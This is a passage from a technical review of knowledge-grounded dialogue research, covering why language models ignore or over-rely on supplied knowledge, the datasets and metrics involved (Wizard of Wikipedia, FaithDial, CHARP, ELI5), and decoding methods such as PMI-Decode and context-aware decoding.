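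The workers often disagreed, however. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, exceeded 0.2, conventionally called "fair", in only three of the 16 sets of judgments. Both MultiWOZ results on knowledge are among the three. For coherence on OpenDialKG, agreement was worse than chance in both comparisons. The MultiWOZ preference is therefore reasonably solid, but GODEL's deficits on the other tasks are all four points or less, which is too small to mean much with agreement this low.

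### Keywords and facts

A list of keywords doesn't state a fact, because "CoD : hit" could come from a reply saying that *Call of Duty* uses hit scan or from one saying that it doesn't. In KPT's training data, the keywords either come from the correct reply or are irrelevant to it. They never contradict the reply, and training never requires the model to resolve a conflict between the keywords and what is stored in its weights. KPT therefore gives little reason to expect a model to follow a passage giving 1985 when its weights make 1995 more likely. The models are also small, with at most 220 million weights.

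Later teams have tried remedies for parts of this problem, but they did not test KPT itself. In *GLM-Dialog*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a Chinese model with 10 billion weights, first on social media conversations and then on dialogues with knowledge. During the first stage, they kept training on the model's original data as a side task to limit forgetting. In the second, they mixed useful snippets of text with irrelevant or incorrect ones, and trained the model to pick out the useful ones and discard the rest while it generated the reply.

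*Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* adds a penalty for answering without the evidence. If d⁻ is the document with the evidence removed, the extra loss is

−log(1 − P(evidence, reply | d⁻, history))

The penalty grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the original reply after the evidence is removed. KPT does the opposite in a tenth of its examples, training the model to produce the reply without the keywords. The penalty is a sensible way to make replies depend on the document, but adding it changed the team's Doc2dial scores by at most 0.2 points.

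A third approach forces a keyword into the reply during generation. *DialFill* (Xue, Takiguchi and Ariki, 2025) takes a name from the retrieved knowledge, puts blanks around it and has the model fill them in. In tests on OpenDialKG with Llama3-8B, the share of replies that ignored the retrieved fact fell from 17.8% to 0.2%. A reply counted as ignoring the fact if it shared no word with the final entity of the retrieved triple.

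The paper's own example shows that a reply can include a name from the given knowledge and still misuse it. The triple lists Richard Howard as the writer of *Les Fleurs du mal*, and the completed reply is "Yes, he did and it won the Richard Howard". The reply counts as using the knowledge because it contains the name, but it treats Richard Howard as a prize instead of a writer.

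## Training replies that ignore the knowledge in Wizard of Wikipedia

Models may also ignore the knowledge they are given because of the data used to fine-tune them. Each wizard in Wizard of Wikipedia picked a relevant sentence before replying, but wizards often added opinions, personal stories and facts from memory. A model trained to imitate them may learn to do the same, whatever its pre-training.

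The instructions encouraged this. Dinan and colleagues told wizards that they had just met a curious person and were eager to discuss the topic, and asked them to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way. Personal remarks are hard to avoid in a conversation like that, such as saying whether you surf when the topic is surfing.

### How much of the human replies the knowledge supports

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. In CMU-DoG, crowd workers discuss films using sections of Wikipedia articles. In TopicalChat, they discuss many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles.

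Two annotators trained in linguistics read 200 training replies from each dataset and judged whether the supplied text alone supported them. Unsupported content counts as "hallucination" here, even if it is true or expresses an opinion or personal experience. In one fully unsupported reply, the wizard had a sentence about time-travel stories in which the hero changes history, and said that their favourite version was in a Harry Potter book.

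| Type of reply | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and cooperative | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Partly supported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Generic, such as "Sounds good" | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

An uncooperative reply is faithful but doesn't fit the conversation. In one case, the apprentice can't find a job, is thinking of retraining as a counsellor, and asks what the wizard does. The wizard answers with a definition of marketing.

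In all three datasets, more than 60% of replies contain something that the supplied text doesn't support. For Wizard of Wikipedia, crowd workers labelled another 4,000 replies and found such content in 74.4% of them. About half of the unsupported replies in that dataset disclose opinions, feelings or experiences.

A reply can add something to the knowledge without ignoring it. Only 25% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies are unsupported or generic and so contain nothing from the knowledge, compared with about 75% in CMU-DoG and 60% in TopicalChat. Length may partly explain the difference, since the supplied text averages 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. The audit also left out turns in which the wizard had clicked "no sentence used".

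### Models that used the knowledge less than people did

A model that imitated the wizards perfectly would include unsupported content in 62% of its replies. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same two annotators judged 200 test replies from each. DoHA is a version of BART that attends to the document and the dialogue history separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with extra input labels used to request faithful replies. The table shows the results for Wizard of Wikipedia. Its second column combines the partly and fully supported replies.

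| Source of replies | Contain unsupported content | Contain some of the knowledge | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 62.0% | 74.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 30.5% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 48.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 66.5% | 42.0% |

With samples of 200, the difference between two rows has a standard error of four to five points. GPT-2's 19-point excess over the wizards is therefore clear, but DoHA's 6.5-point excess could be chance. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, GPT-2 exceeded the human writers by about 15 points.

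The second column is more relevant to whether models ignore their knowledge. Three-quarters of the wizards' replies used at least some of the knowledge, but fewer than a third of GPT-2's did. GPT-2 ignored the knowledge much more often than the people it learned from, so the training replies can't fully explain why it did.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons for the excess but test none of them. During training, a model always continues from human words, so at test time its own early mistakes may lead to more. The loss function requires it to give some probability to every training reply, including the bad ones. Random sampling can pick an unsupported word even when a supported one is more probable. Finally, the model may have learned biases from internet text in pre-training, so the audit does not rule out pre-training as a cause.

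Later evidence supports the suggestion about sampling. The audit used nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. Yang, Si and Lin (2025) compared ways of choosing tokens with the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*. On one automatic measure of faithfulness, the model scored 86.9 with greedy decoding and 79.7 with nucleus sampling. A difference that large could explain some of GPT-2's excess, though probably not most of it.

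*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) introduced CTRL's labels. During training, labels in the input indicate whether the human reply uses the first person, how many of its words occur in the knowledge, and whether a classifier classifies it as supported by the knowledge. At test time, the labels are always those for the most faithful kind of reply. With these labels, human ratings of T5's faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5, while ratings of its relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66.

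A drawback of the labels is that the model may recite the knowledge regardless of what the other person has said. In one conversation, someone says their balance is so poor that even riding a bicycle is hard. GPT-2 with the labels replies that people also use unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking. In the audit, 42% of CTRL's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were uncooperative in this way.

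Rashkin and colleagues also tried discarding the unfaithful training replies, which left about 12,000 of 73,571. The classifier rated 91.9% of the resulting T5's replies on familiar topics as supported by the knowledge, compared with 45.1% for a T5 trained on all the replies. The comparison is biased toward the filtered model because the same classifier helped choose its training data. Even so, such a large gain from removing five-sixths of the data is good evidence that the removed replies were harmful.

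### The same conversations with edited replies

*FaithDial*, by several of the researchers behind the audit, kept the conversations and rewrote the replies. Ten trained crowd workers classified each wizard reply and edited it according to its fault:

- If a reply contained unsupported content, they replaced that content with supplied facts in new words.
- If the knowledge could not answer the apprentice's question, they had the wizard admit this and offer a related fact.
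- If a reply was generic, they added something from the knowledge.
- If it was supported but uncooperative, they made it fit the conversation.

The edits also turned the wizard into a bot. In one original conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs, and the wizard claims to love it. In the edited version, the wizard says it can't surf because it is a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks, and describes how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore.

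The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' turns, mostly because those turns no longer made sense after the preceding reply was edited. The edited dataset has 5,649 conversations and 50,761 turns. Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful, whereas only 20.9% of the wizards' original replies were.

The researchers then fine-tuned one T5 model on each version and tested both on edited conversations. They used a classifier and human raters to check the replies for unsupported content.

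| T5 fine-tuned on | Flagged by the classifier | Unsupported according to human raters | Word overlap with the knowledge (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% | 61.7 |
| *FaithDial* | 4.3% | 23.2% | 59.2 |

Fine-tuning on the edited replies in *FaithDial* more than halved the rate of unsupported replies, according to human raters, even though *FaithDial* has only 4,094 training conversations and Wizard of Wikipedia has 18,430. So the replies used for fine-tuning have a large effect on faithfulness.

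But the classifier overstates the improvement. Human raters found unsupported content in 23.2% of the replies from the *FaithDial* model, over five times the classifier's figure. The classifier's training examples of hallucination were original replies, while most of its examples of faithfulness were edited ones, so it may partly be detecting the editors' style.

Zhu and colleagues measure knowledge utility on this dataset by word overlap with the knowledge. This overlap does not reflect the improvement in faithfulness, since it is slightly higher for the less faithful model. The editors had avoided copying, so a model trained on their replies paraphrases more.

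The benefit also carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, human raters found unsupported content in 41.0% of replies from the T5 trained on *FaithDial* and 71.4% of those from a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the rates were 48.4% and 68.4%. On both datasets, however, they found the *FaithDial* model's faithful replies less cooperative.

### What faulty replies cannot explain

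Faulty training replies can explain why a model grounds its answers badly after fine-tuning. But Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-RG and T5 on the same datasets in the same way, so faulty replies alone cannot explain why T5-RG used less of the knowledge than T5.

They are an especially poor explanation for MultiWOZ, where T5-RG's loss was steadiest, because the training replies there hardly ever ignore the dialogue acts.

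The two explanations are compatible, though, and may reinforce each other. A Wizard of Wikipedia reply that contains nothing from the knowledge trains a model to answer from the dialogue history, as every example in response-generation pre-training does. Fifty of these dialogues contain about 225 wizard replies. If the audit's proportions hold, about 170 of them train the model to use the knowledge and 55 do not. T5-RG had already learned from millions of replies without any knowledge in the input, so those 55 could have made it slower to learn to use the knowledge. This may partly explain why it did so badly on Wizard of Wikipedia after 50 dialogues.

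In *FaithDial*, the choice of starting model mattered much more when the training replies were faulty, which fits this idea. When the models were trained on the original replies, the classifier flagged GPT-2's replies 13.6 points more often than T5's. With the edited replies, the gap was 1.5 points. However, GPT-2 and T5 differ in many ways besides their training data, and DialoGPT's extra conversational training made almost no difference to this score.

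A direct test would be to fine-tune T5 and T5-RG on 50 original dialogues and, separately, on the edited versions of the same 50. If T5-RG still did worse than T5 after training on the edited replies, the pre-training would be harmful on its own. If it did as well as T5, the harm would depend on faulty replies in the fine-tuning data.

### Models that neglect the conversation

Training on edited replies also seems to have a drawback. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *CHARP* that models trained on *FaithDial* stay close to the knowledge but neglect the dialogue history, the opposite of the fault attributed to T5-RG. Zhu and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they gave their models too many keywords.

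The first evidence comes from removing the conversation history. The researchers fine-tuned GODEL-base on complete *FaithDial* conversations, then tested it with only the last few turns or with no previous turns. BERTScore, in the table, compares the meaning of two texts using a language model's representations of their words.

| History supplied at test time | BLEU against the human reply | BERTScore with the human reply | BERTScore with the knowledge |
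|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 15.5 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Last three | 15.3 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| Last two | 15.1 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| Last one | 14.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| None | 13.1 | 66.6 | 82.1 |

When the model was not given the message it was answering, it kept most of its BLEU score, and its replies were closer to the knowledge. The classifier from *FaithDial* flagged none of these replies. Another GODEL-base model, fine-tuned and tested without any dialogue history, still had a BLEU score of 12.7.

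Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the history, but the same numbers could arise if the history contained little that the reply needed. The most that a model can gain from reading it is

value of the history = H(reply | knowledge) − H(reply | history, knowledge)

where H is the uncertainty about the reply. In *FaithDial* this value is probably small. The wizard had picked the sentence to suit the conversation, and the editors then confined the reply to that sentence. Much of what the history could contribute is therefore already present in the choice of knowledge, and training gives the model little reason to read the earlier turns.

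The researchers built their probing set, CHARP, to separate the two possibilities. Annotators rewrote 1,080 *FaithDial* examples so that the knowledge contained a relevant fact and a distracting one. Each example has an easy version, in which the last message shows which fact is relevant, and a hard version, in which only the earlier turns do.

In one example, a user mentions a sister who bakes for Ladurée in France. In the hard version, the user later asks where else she could work, in a country with great opportunities for bakers. The provided knowledge lists about 34,000 bakeries in France and 10,000 in Germany. A good answer suggests Germany, because she already works in France, but a model trained on *FaithDial* repeated both figures. In the easy version, the question adds "other than France", and the model mentioned only Germany but still didn't suggest that she move there.

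Human annotators judged whether each reply properly addressed the user without adding unsupported information. The table includes Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further on tasks written as instructions. The last three models were not fine-tuned on *FaithDial*. Their prompts included three example conversations instead.

| Model | Correct, easy version | Correct, hard version | Flagged by the classifier, hard version |
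|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base, fine-tuned | 23% | 10% | 1.9% |
| GODEL-base, fine-tuned | 21% | 13% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 36% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, three examples | 26% | 13% | 54.0% |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 66% | 56% | 22.8% |
| Mixtral, three examples | 71% | 64% | 16.3% |

The fine-tuned models usually failed by repeating all of the knowledge or only the irrelevant part. On the hard version, these two errors made up 69% of Flan-T5-base's replies and 67% of GODEL-base's. Another 14% and 12% were claims not to know the answer, even though the knowledge contained it. Models learn to reply this way from *FaithDial*, in which the wizard admits when it can't answer.

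The two Llama models offer the closest comparison. Fine-tuning on *FaithDial* raised the share of fully correct replies to the hard questions from 13% to 27% and almost eliminated unsupported content, but it also made the model less likely to answer the question. Without fine-tuning, another 37% of replies answered the question but added something unsupported, so the model answered 50% of the hard questions in total, compared with 27% after fine-tuning.

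Fine-tuned models also did badly on the easy questions, which need only the last message, so the neglect isn't specific to the earlier turns. Their scores fell by 8 to 13 points from the easy questions to the hard ones, about the same as the drop of 7 to 13 points for the other models. The distracting fact may cause much of the problem. In *FaithDial*, the supplied sentence is normally the one the wizard chose to use, so a model rarely has to leave part of it out. Ghaddar and colleagues note that poor results on the easy questions would suggest a mismatch between the probing set and the training data.

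The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, because none of the six models was trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, each of which also came with one chosen sentence. A model trained on the original replies might recite distracting facts just as often.

### Scores that missed the fault

Standard scores did not reveal this problem. On the hard questions, GODEL-base had a BLEU score of 18.7, higher than its 14.5 on the unedited versions of the same examples. The reference replies in CHARP copy more of the knowledge, so replies that recite the knowledge overlap with them more.

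The classifier's results are misleading here. It flagged 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies to the hard questions and 16.3% of Mixtral's, although only 13% of GODEL-base's replies were correct, compared with 64% of Mixtral's. It also flagged 16.0% of the human reference replies. The classifier reads only the knowledge and the reply, so it cannot detect that a suggestion about someone's sister comes from an earlier turn. BERTScore with the knowledge also ignores earlier turns. GODEL-base scored 81.7 on the hard questions, and the human references scored 69.9.

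In the human evaluation in *FaithDial*, T5's cooperativeness rating improved from 2.97 to 3.63 out of 4. This doesn't contradict CHARP, because restating the supplied sentence in a friendly way is usually a decent answer when the sentence is entirely relevant.

A judge that also reads the dialogue history does much better. Ghaddar and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the history, the knowledge and the reference reply, and asked it to sort the model's reply into the human annotators' categories. Its kappa agreement with the annotators was 0.89 on the easy questions and 0.88 on the hard ones. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) adopts part of this idea. It uses Claude to judge replies on *FaithDial*, with instructions to count a fact as supported if it comes from either the knowledge or the dialogue history.

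The choice of measure still affects the conclusion. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the same Llama 2 replies scored 28.5 on one automatic measure of faithfulness and 86.9 on another, where higher scores are better on both.

### Newer models

Chat models not fine-tuned on these datasets can similarly become less coherent with the conversation when they are made to follow the knowledge more closely. Yang and colleagues tested context-aware decoding, which amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without the knowledge. It raised Llama 2's faithfulness on *FaithDial* from 86.9 to 90.4 on the more generous measure, but lowered its coherence with the conversation from 57.3 to 52.8.

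Their own method instead adds the two predictions together. If each token has one score with the knowledge in the input and another without it, the combined score is

α × (score with knowledge) + (1 − α) × (score without knowledge)

The weight α gives the knowledge more influence when the predictions with and without it disagree, or when the model is more confident with it. A further step favours tokens related to the supplied text. Faithfulness reached 90.8 and coherence stayed at 57.6. The score without knowledge estimates P(reply | history), the same probability that response-generation training teaches. This score evidently helps a reply fit the conversation, provided the model gives it less weight when the two inputs conflict.

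Newer models can also be faithful by saying little. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained several models on replies that cite numbered passages. A one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model stopped producing unsupported claims, but it didn't cite the passages either. It had learned to give noncommittal replies without specific facts, so its perfect hallucination score doesn't measure whether it used the knowledge.

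In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on conversations that require both inputs. They collected 666 conversations, averaging eight turns, and tested 13 open-weight models on one question from each. Of the questions that the documents could at least partly answer, 45.7% made no sense without the earlier turns. When the models received the relevant passages directly, the best faithfulness score was 0.65, from gpt-oss-120b, compared with 0.85 for the reference answers. The gap of 0.20 is more informative than the model's score alone, because the reference answers also score well below 1. Models also did worse when the user questioned or misunderstood an earlier answer than when they asked an ordinary follow-up question.

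*MTRAG-UN* doesn't show how much of this difficulty comes from the conversation and how much from the questions themselves. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares models given the same task all at once or over several turns, with a document search at each turn. They performed worse when the task was spread over several turns. Some of the loss occurred when the system reformulated the question for the search, and some occurred because evidence got lost during the conversation, but only the second resembles a model ignoring what it has been given.

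Stronger models make such errors too. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding over several turns, then checked whether the sources they cited supported their claims. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. The models had to find their own sources, so this figure includes both failed searches and failures to use the text they found.

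## A question-answering system that did as well with random documents

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested their own question-answering system, which led a public leaderboard at the time, by swapping its passages for irrelevant ones. The swap made almost no difference to the system's performance. Zhu and colleagues never ran this test on T5-RG.

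### Real and random passages

The questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like why almost all boats are white and other users write answers a paragraph or more long. A retriever found seven Wikipedia passages for each question, and a generator with 486 million weights read the question and passages and wrote the answer. Krishna and colleagues pre-trained the generator on about 28,000 old books, mostly novels, from Project Gutenberg. They then fine-tuned it on ELI5 for 100,000 steps, with the retrieved passages in the input.

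At test time, they replaced the seven passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L in the table measures similarity to human answers.

| Answers | ROUGE-L | Word overlap with the retrieved passages | Word overlap with the random paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with the retrieved passages | 24.42 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| Written with random paragraphs | 24.20 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| Written by people | – | 54.1 | 40.2 |

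The ROUGE-L result is weak evidence by itself, because the measure barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones on this dataset. An answer that repeats the question five times scores 20.0. The longest human answer to each question scores 21.2, which is lower than the system's score, even though judges preferred the human answers to the system's by 68% to 14%.

Judges also compared the system's answers when it was given real passages with its answers when it was given random ones. They preferred the answers from real passages in 78 cases and those from random passages in 64, and called 51 ties. The gap of 14 is only slightly more than one standard error. When the generator sampled its words more freely, judges preferred the answers from random passages, 63 to 52.

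Judges did favor the real passages in one small comparison of factual correctness, choosing answers written with them ten times and those written with random paragraphs twice, with nine ties. But with freer sampling and 82 judgments, answers written with random paragraphs had a slight lead on correctness too, so the real passages may have helped accuracy a little or not at all.

Bad search results don't explain the outcome. For about 23% of the questions, the retriever had found a page that annotators had marked as supporting the answer. On those questions, ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved passages and 23.91 with random ones.

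### How overlap would have misled

Answers written with the passages scored 52.3 for overlap with them, and answers written without them scored 51.2, so only about one point depends on the generator having had the passages. About 39 points would arise with any passage, since all English text shares words such as "the" and "in", and another 12 or so come from being about the same topic.

Krishna and colleagues also measured the overlap without common words, counting only nouns, names and numbers that did not occur in the question. The difference was still small. Of those words in the answers written with the real passages, 34.4% appeared in the passages, compared with 31.7% for the answers written with random paragraphs. For the human answers, the figure was 28.8%.

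The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' knowledge utility on Wizard of Wikipedia and PersonaChat, which is also a word-overlap score. Some of the overlap must come from the topic of the conversation, and we can't tell how much without a swap. The problem matters less on MultiWOZ, since a model can't guess a phone number from the topic.

Researchers can also swap the knowledge after the model has written its reply, which tests the measure instead of the model. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) did this for grounded dialogue, using a measure that generates questions from a reply and looks for the answers in the knowledge. When the knowledge came from a different conversation, 99.6% of the questions had no answer in it. Word overlap is far less sensitive. In the ELI5 experiment, it fell only from 52.3 to 38.8 when measured against the wrong passages.

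### Fine-tuning data or pre-training?

Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations, both about the dataset. The first is that the human answers have little in common with the retrieved passages, so training does little to make the generator use them. Their perplexity figures support this. Adding the passages lowered perplexity from 18.1 to 17.8, which reduces the loss by ln(18.1/17.8), or 0.017 nats per token. For a 100-token answer, the reduction is 1.7 nats, not much more than the 1.39 nats gained by knowing which of four equally likely hotels to name.

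The passages may often have contained little useful information. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) reports that documents from a Bing search contained enough information to answer only 45% of the ELI5 questions it examined.

The second explanation is that most of the test questions were not new. Annotators compared 300 validation questions with similar ones from the training set and found that at least 81% had a paraphrase there. The generator could therefore answer from stored knowledge, which explains why ignoring the passages hurt its test performance so little. For this to explain why the generator learned to ignore them, the training questions must also repeat one another. They probably do, but the 81% figure measures only the overlap between the validation and training sets.

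The evidence for this second explanation is mixed. Copying the longest answer from the seven most similar training questions scored 21.1 on ROUGE-L, higher than two earlier systems with retrieval. But the generator scored slightly lower on questions with a paraphrase in the training set (24.3) than on those without one (24.8). Repeating the swap on only the questions without a paraphrase would be a better test.

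Pre-training on novels could have contributed too. Like response-generation pre-training, it never included a separate reference text for the model to use. But it does reward a model for using its input, because names and events in a novel recur over thousands of words. Krishna and colleagues had also tried pre-training on Wikipedia, but those models wrote very short and sometimes incoherent answers, so they can't be usefully compared with the models pre-trained on novels.

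Results from other systems point to the dataset. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG, which combines a retriever with a generator. The generator is BART, which learned by filling gaps in text, not from novels. On the ELI5 test set, BART alone had a ROUGE-L of 20.6, while RAG had 14.1 and another BART system with retrieval had 17.4. The same design benefits from documents when the answers depend on them. On Natural Questions, where the answer is usually a short phrase in the passage, RAG got 44.5% of answers exactly right, compared with 28.9% for a T5 of similar size without documents.

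These features of the dataset cannot explain why T5-RG did worse than T5 after the same fine-tuning, and neither can faulty training replies. The ELI5 experiment does show that a model can train for 100,000 steps with passages in its input and still not learn to use them. For grounded pre-training to work, the supplied text has to make the replies easier to predict. The keywords in KPT usually do this, because most keyword strings contain words from the reply.

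### A generator whose documents had become useless

A year earlier, Lewis and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that RAG's retriever "collapsed" on tasks such as story generation, returning the same documents whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore the documents, and RAG performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these tasks may depend less on facts, or that long outputs may give the retriever a weaker training signal. They report this in a short appendix, without scores.

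The sequence of events limits what we can infer from this about T5-RG. Once every input came with the same documents, they held no information about the right output, so the generator could do no better than learn to ignore them. In the ELI5 system, the retriever was trained separately and its passages stayed on topic, yet the generator hardly used them.

### The log ratio

Swapping documents gives one result for a whole test set, while the log ratio measures how much a single reply depends on the knowledge. It is the reply's log-probability given the history and the knowledge, minus its log-probability given the history alone. Both log-probabilities are sums over the reply's tokens, so the ratio can be split by token to show which words depend on the knowledge.

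Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, use this ratio, known in statistics as pointwise mutual information (PMI), to detect faithful replies. They tested it on three models' replies to conversations in Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which annotators had labelled as fully supported or not. The log ratio identified the supported replies with an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Q² and 0.53 for word overlap. Its score fell to 0.64 when they removed the dialogue history from the formula, partly because a reply such as "it is a comedy" makes sense only if the reader knows what "it" refers to.

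The probabilities came from BLOOM, a separate language model, so the score measures whether the document makes the reply more predictable to BLOOM, which doesn't show that the model that wrote the reply used the document. Testing whether T5-RG used the document would require T5-RG's own probabilities.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee that every detail is right. The reply "Radiohead are an English rock band from Abingdon, formed in 1995" gets the year wrong when the passage gives 1985. But if five words copied from the passage each gain 2 nats and the wrong year loses 3, the total is still +7.

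### Using the ratio to choose words

The same ratio can steer a model while it writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call their version context-aware decoding, where "context" means the supplied text. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token twice, with and without the text, and the method combines them:

new probability ∝ P(with) × (P(with) / P(without))^α

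The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength. Suppose a model given the Radiohead passage has written "They've been together since", and its weights favour the wrong year.

| Next word | P(with passage) | P(without) | Ratio | New probability, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 1985 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 0.89 |
| school | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

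The passage had made 1985 eight times more likely, but not likely enough to win. Multiplying by the ratio puts it well ahead.

Nandwani and colleagues weight the two terms differently in their method, PMI-Decode:

score = (1 − α) log P(with) + α log(P(with) / P(without))

This simplifies to log P(with) − α log P(without). At α = 0.5, 1985 scores 0.58 and 1995 scores −0.58. These scores are half the logarithms of the unscaled products in context-aware decoding at α = 1, so both methods rank the words the same way. In general, a strength of α in context-aware decoding corresponds to α/(1 + α) in PMI-Decode.

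Relying too much on the ratio produces nonsense. If the passage raises the probability of "Abingdon" from 0.000001 to 0.0001, its ratio is 100. At α = 1, PMI-Decode uses only the ratio, so it would write "They've been together since Abingdon". To prevent this, it chooses only from the most probable words, taking just enough of them to reach a total probability such as 0.6. Here that leaves 1995 and 1985. But if the model gave 1995 a probability of 0.7 with the passage, 1995 would be the only word left, and no value of α could correct the error.

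Neither method can help a model that ignores the text completely, because the two probabilities are then equal and there is nothing to amplify. These methods would probably have done little for the ELI5 system. Applying them to T5-RG could help explain the deficit. A large improvement would mean that the facts did affect T5-RG's probabilities, but too weakly to change its replies.

### Results on grounded dialogue

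Nandwani and colleagues fine-tuned BART on three grounded dialogue datasets and compared PMI-Decode with ordinary beam search. They measured faithfulness with Q² and similarity to the human reply with BLEU.

| Dataset | Q², ordinary → PMI-Decode | BLEU, ordinary → PMI-Decode |
|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | 0.63 → 0.65 | 30.6 → 29.0 |
| TopicalChat | 0.68 → 0.73 | 6.6 → 5.7 |
| *FaithDial* | 0.83 → 0.87 | 13.5 → 12.4 |

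Six annotators judged 100 examples from the first two datasets and found PMI-Decode's replies 15% more faithful on both. They rated its replies slightly more relevant on MultiDoc2Dial and slightly less relevant on TopicalChat. They judged 92% and 93% of its replies grammatical, down from 96%.

In one example, BART gave a generic reply like those that may have hurt T5-RG's performance. A user had let their car insurance lapse during military service, and the document explained how to avoid a penalty. With beam search, BART replied that it had found no relevant information, a sentence that occurs in about 1,800 training examples. With PMI-Decode, the same model described the procedure. A stock reply is about as probable with the document as without it, so the ratio of the two probabilities is low. For the same reason, PMI-Decode has trouble with greetings and goodbyes, which don't depend on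 any document.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with context-aware decoding, so faithfulness in grounded dialogue seems to improve modestly, but replies tend to fit the conversation less well.

### Results on newer models

Context-aware decoding produced its largest gains in early models that had not been trained on instructions. Shi and colleagues tested it on NQ-Swap, a dataset that creates knowledge conflicts by replacing the answer in each passage with a different name. The method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%. Flan-T5, which had been trained on instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

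Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found the same trade-off in six newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. On passages that contradicted stored knowledge, context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1. On ordinary passages, it lowered the average from 74.7 to 72.6, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 6.2 points.

The loss occurs because the ratio barely raises the score of an answer that the model already knows. One question asks who plays Zoey in *I Love You, Man*, and the passage says "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama answered correctly without the special decoding, but answered "Zooey Rice" with it. Suppose the actress's name has a probability of 0.80 with the passage and 0.75 without it, and the character's name has 0.15 and 0.01. With α = 1, multiplying each probability with the passage by its ratio gives 0.85 for the actress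 and 2.25 for the character, so the model answers with the character's name.

Lee, Park and Lim also measured how much these models depend on the passage by replacing it with one from another question. The log-probability of the words in the model's answer fell by several nats per token. This was a word-level version of the random-document test on ELI5, but the result was very different. Current models do use a passage when it contains a short answer. The result may not hold for long answers or conversation, where the passage may determine much less of the reply.

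Some methods reduce the harm on ordinary passages. Lee, Park and Lim compare the normal prompt with two altered ones, one with a random passage and one with an instruction to ignore the passage. Their method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took about three times as long as normal generation.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps an answer if it already appears in the passage and uses contrastive decoding only if it doesn't. The gains were 12.5 and 2.3 points, and on ordinary passages the method made 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. Its basic check looks for the exact words of a short answer, and a version for one-sentence answers requires every content word not in the question to appear in the passage. Many good dialogue replies would fail that check because they paraphrase.

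Real searches also often return irrelevant passages, which creates a further difficulty. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested seven techniques for controlling how models use supplied text, including two related decoding methods, on up to 11 models. On two realistic datasets, the gain averaged across all kinds of passage was close to zero. Techniques that made models follow relevant text more closely tended to make them worse at ignoring irrelevant text, and no technique did both well.

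## Instruction tuning that first raises and then lowers reliance on supplied text

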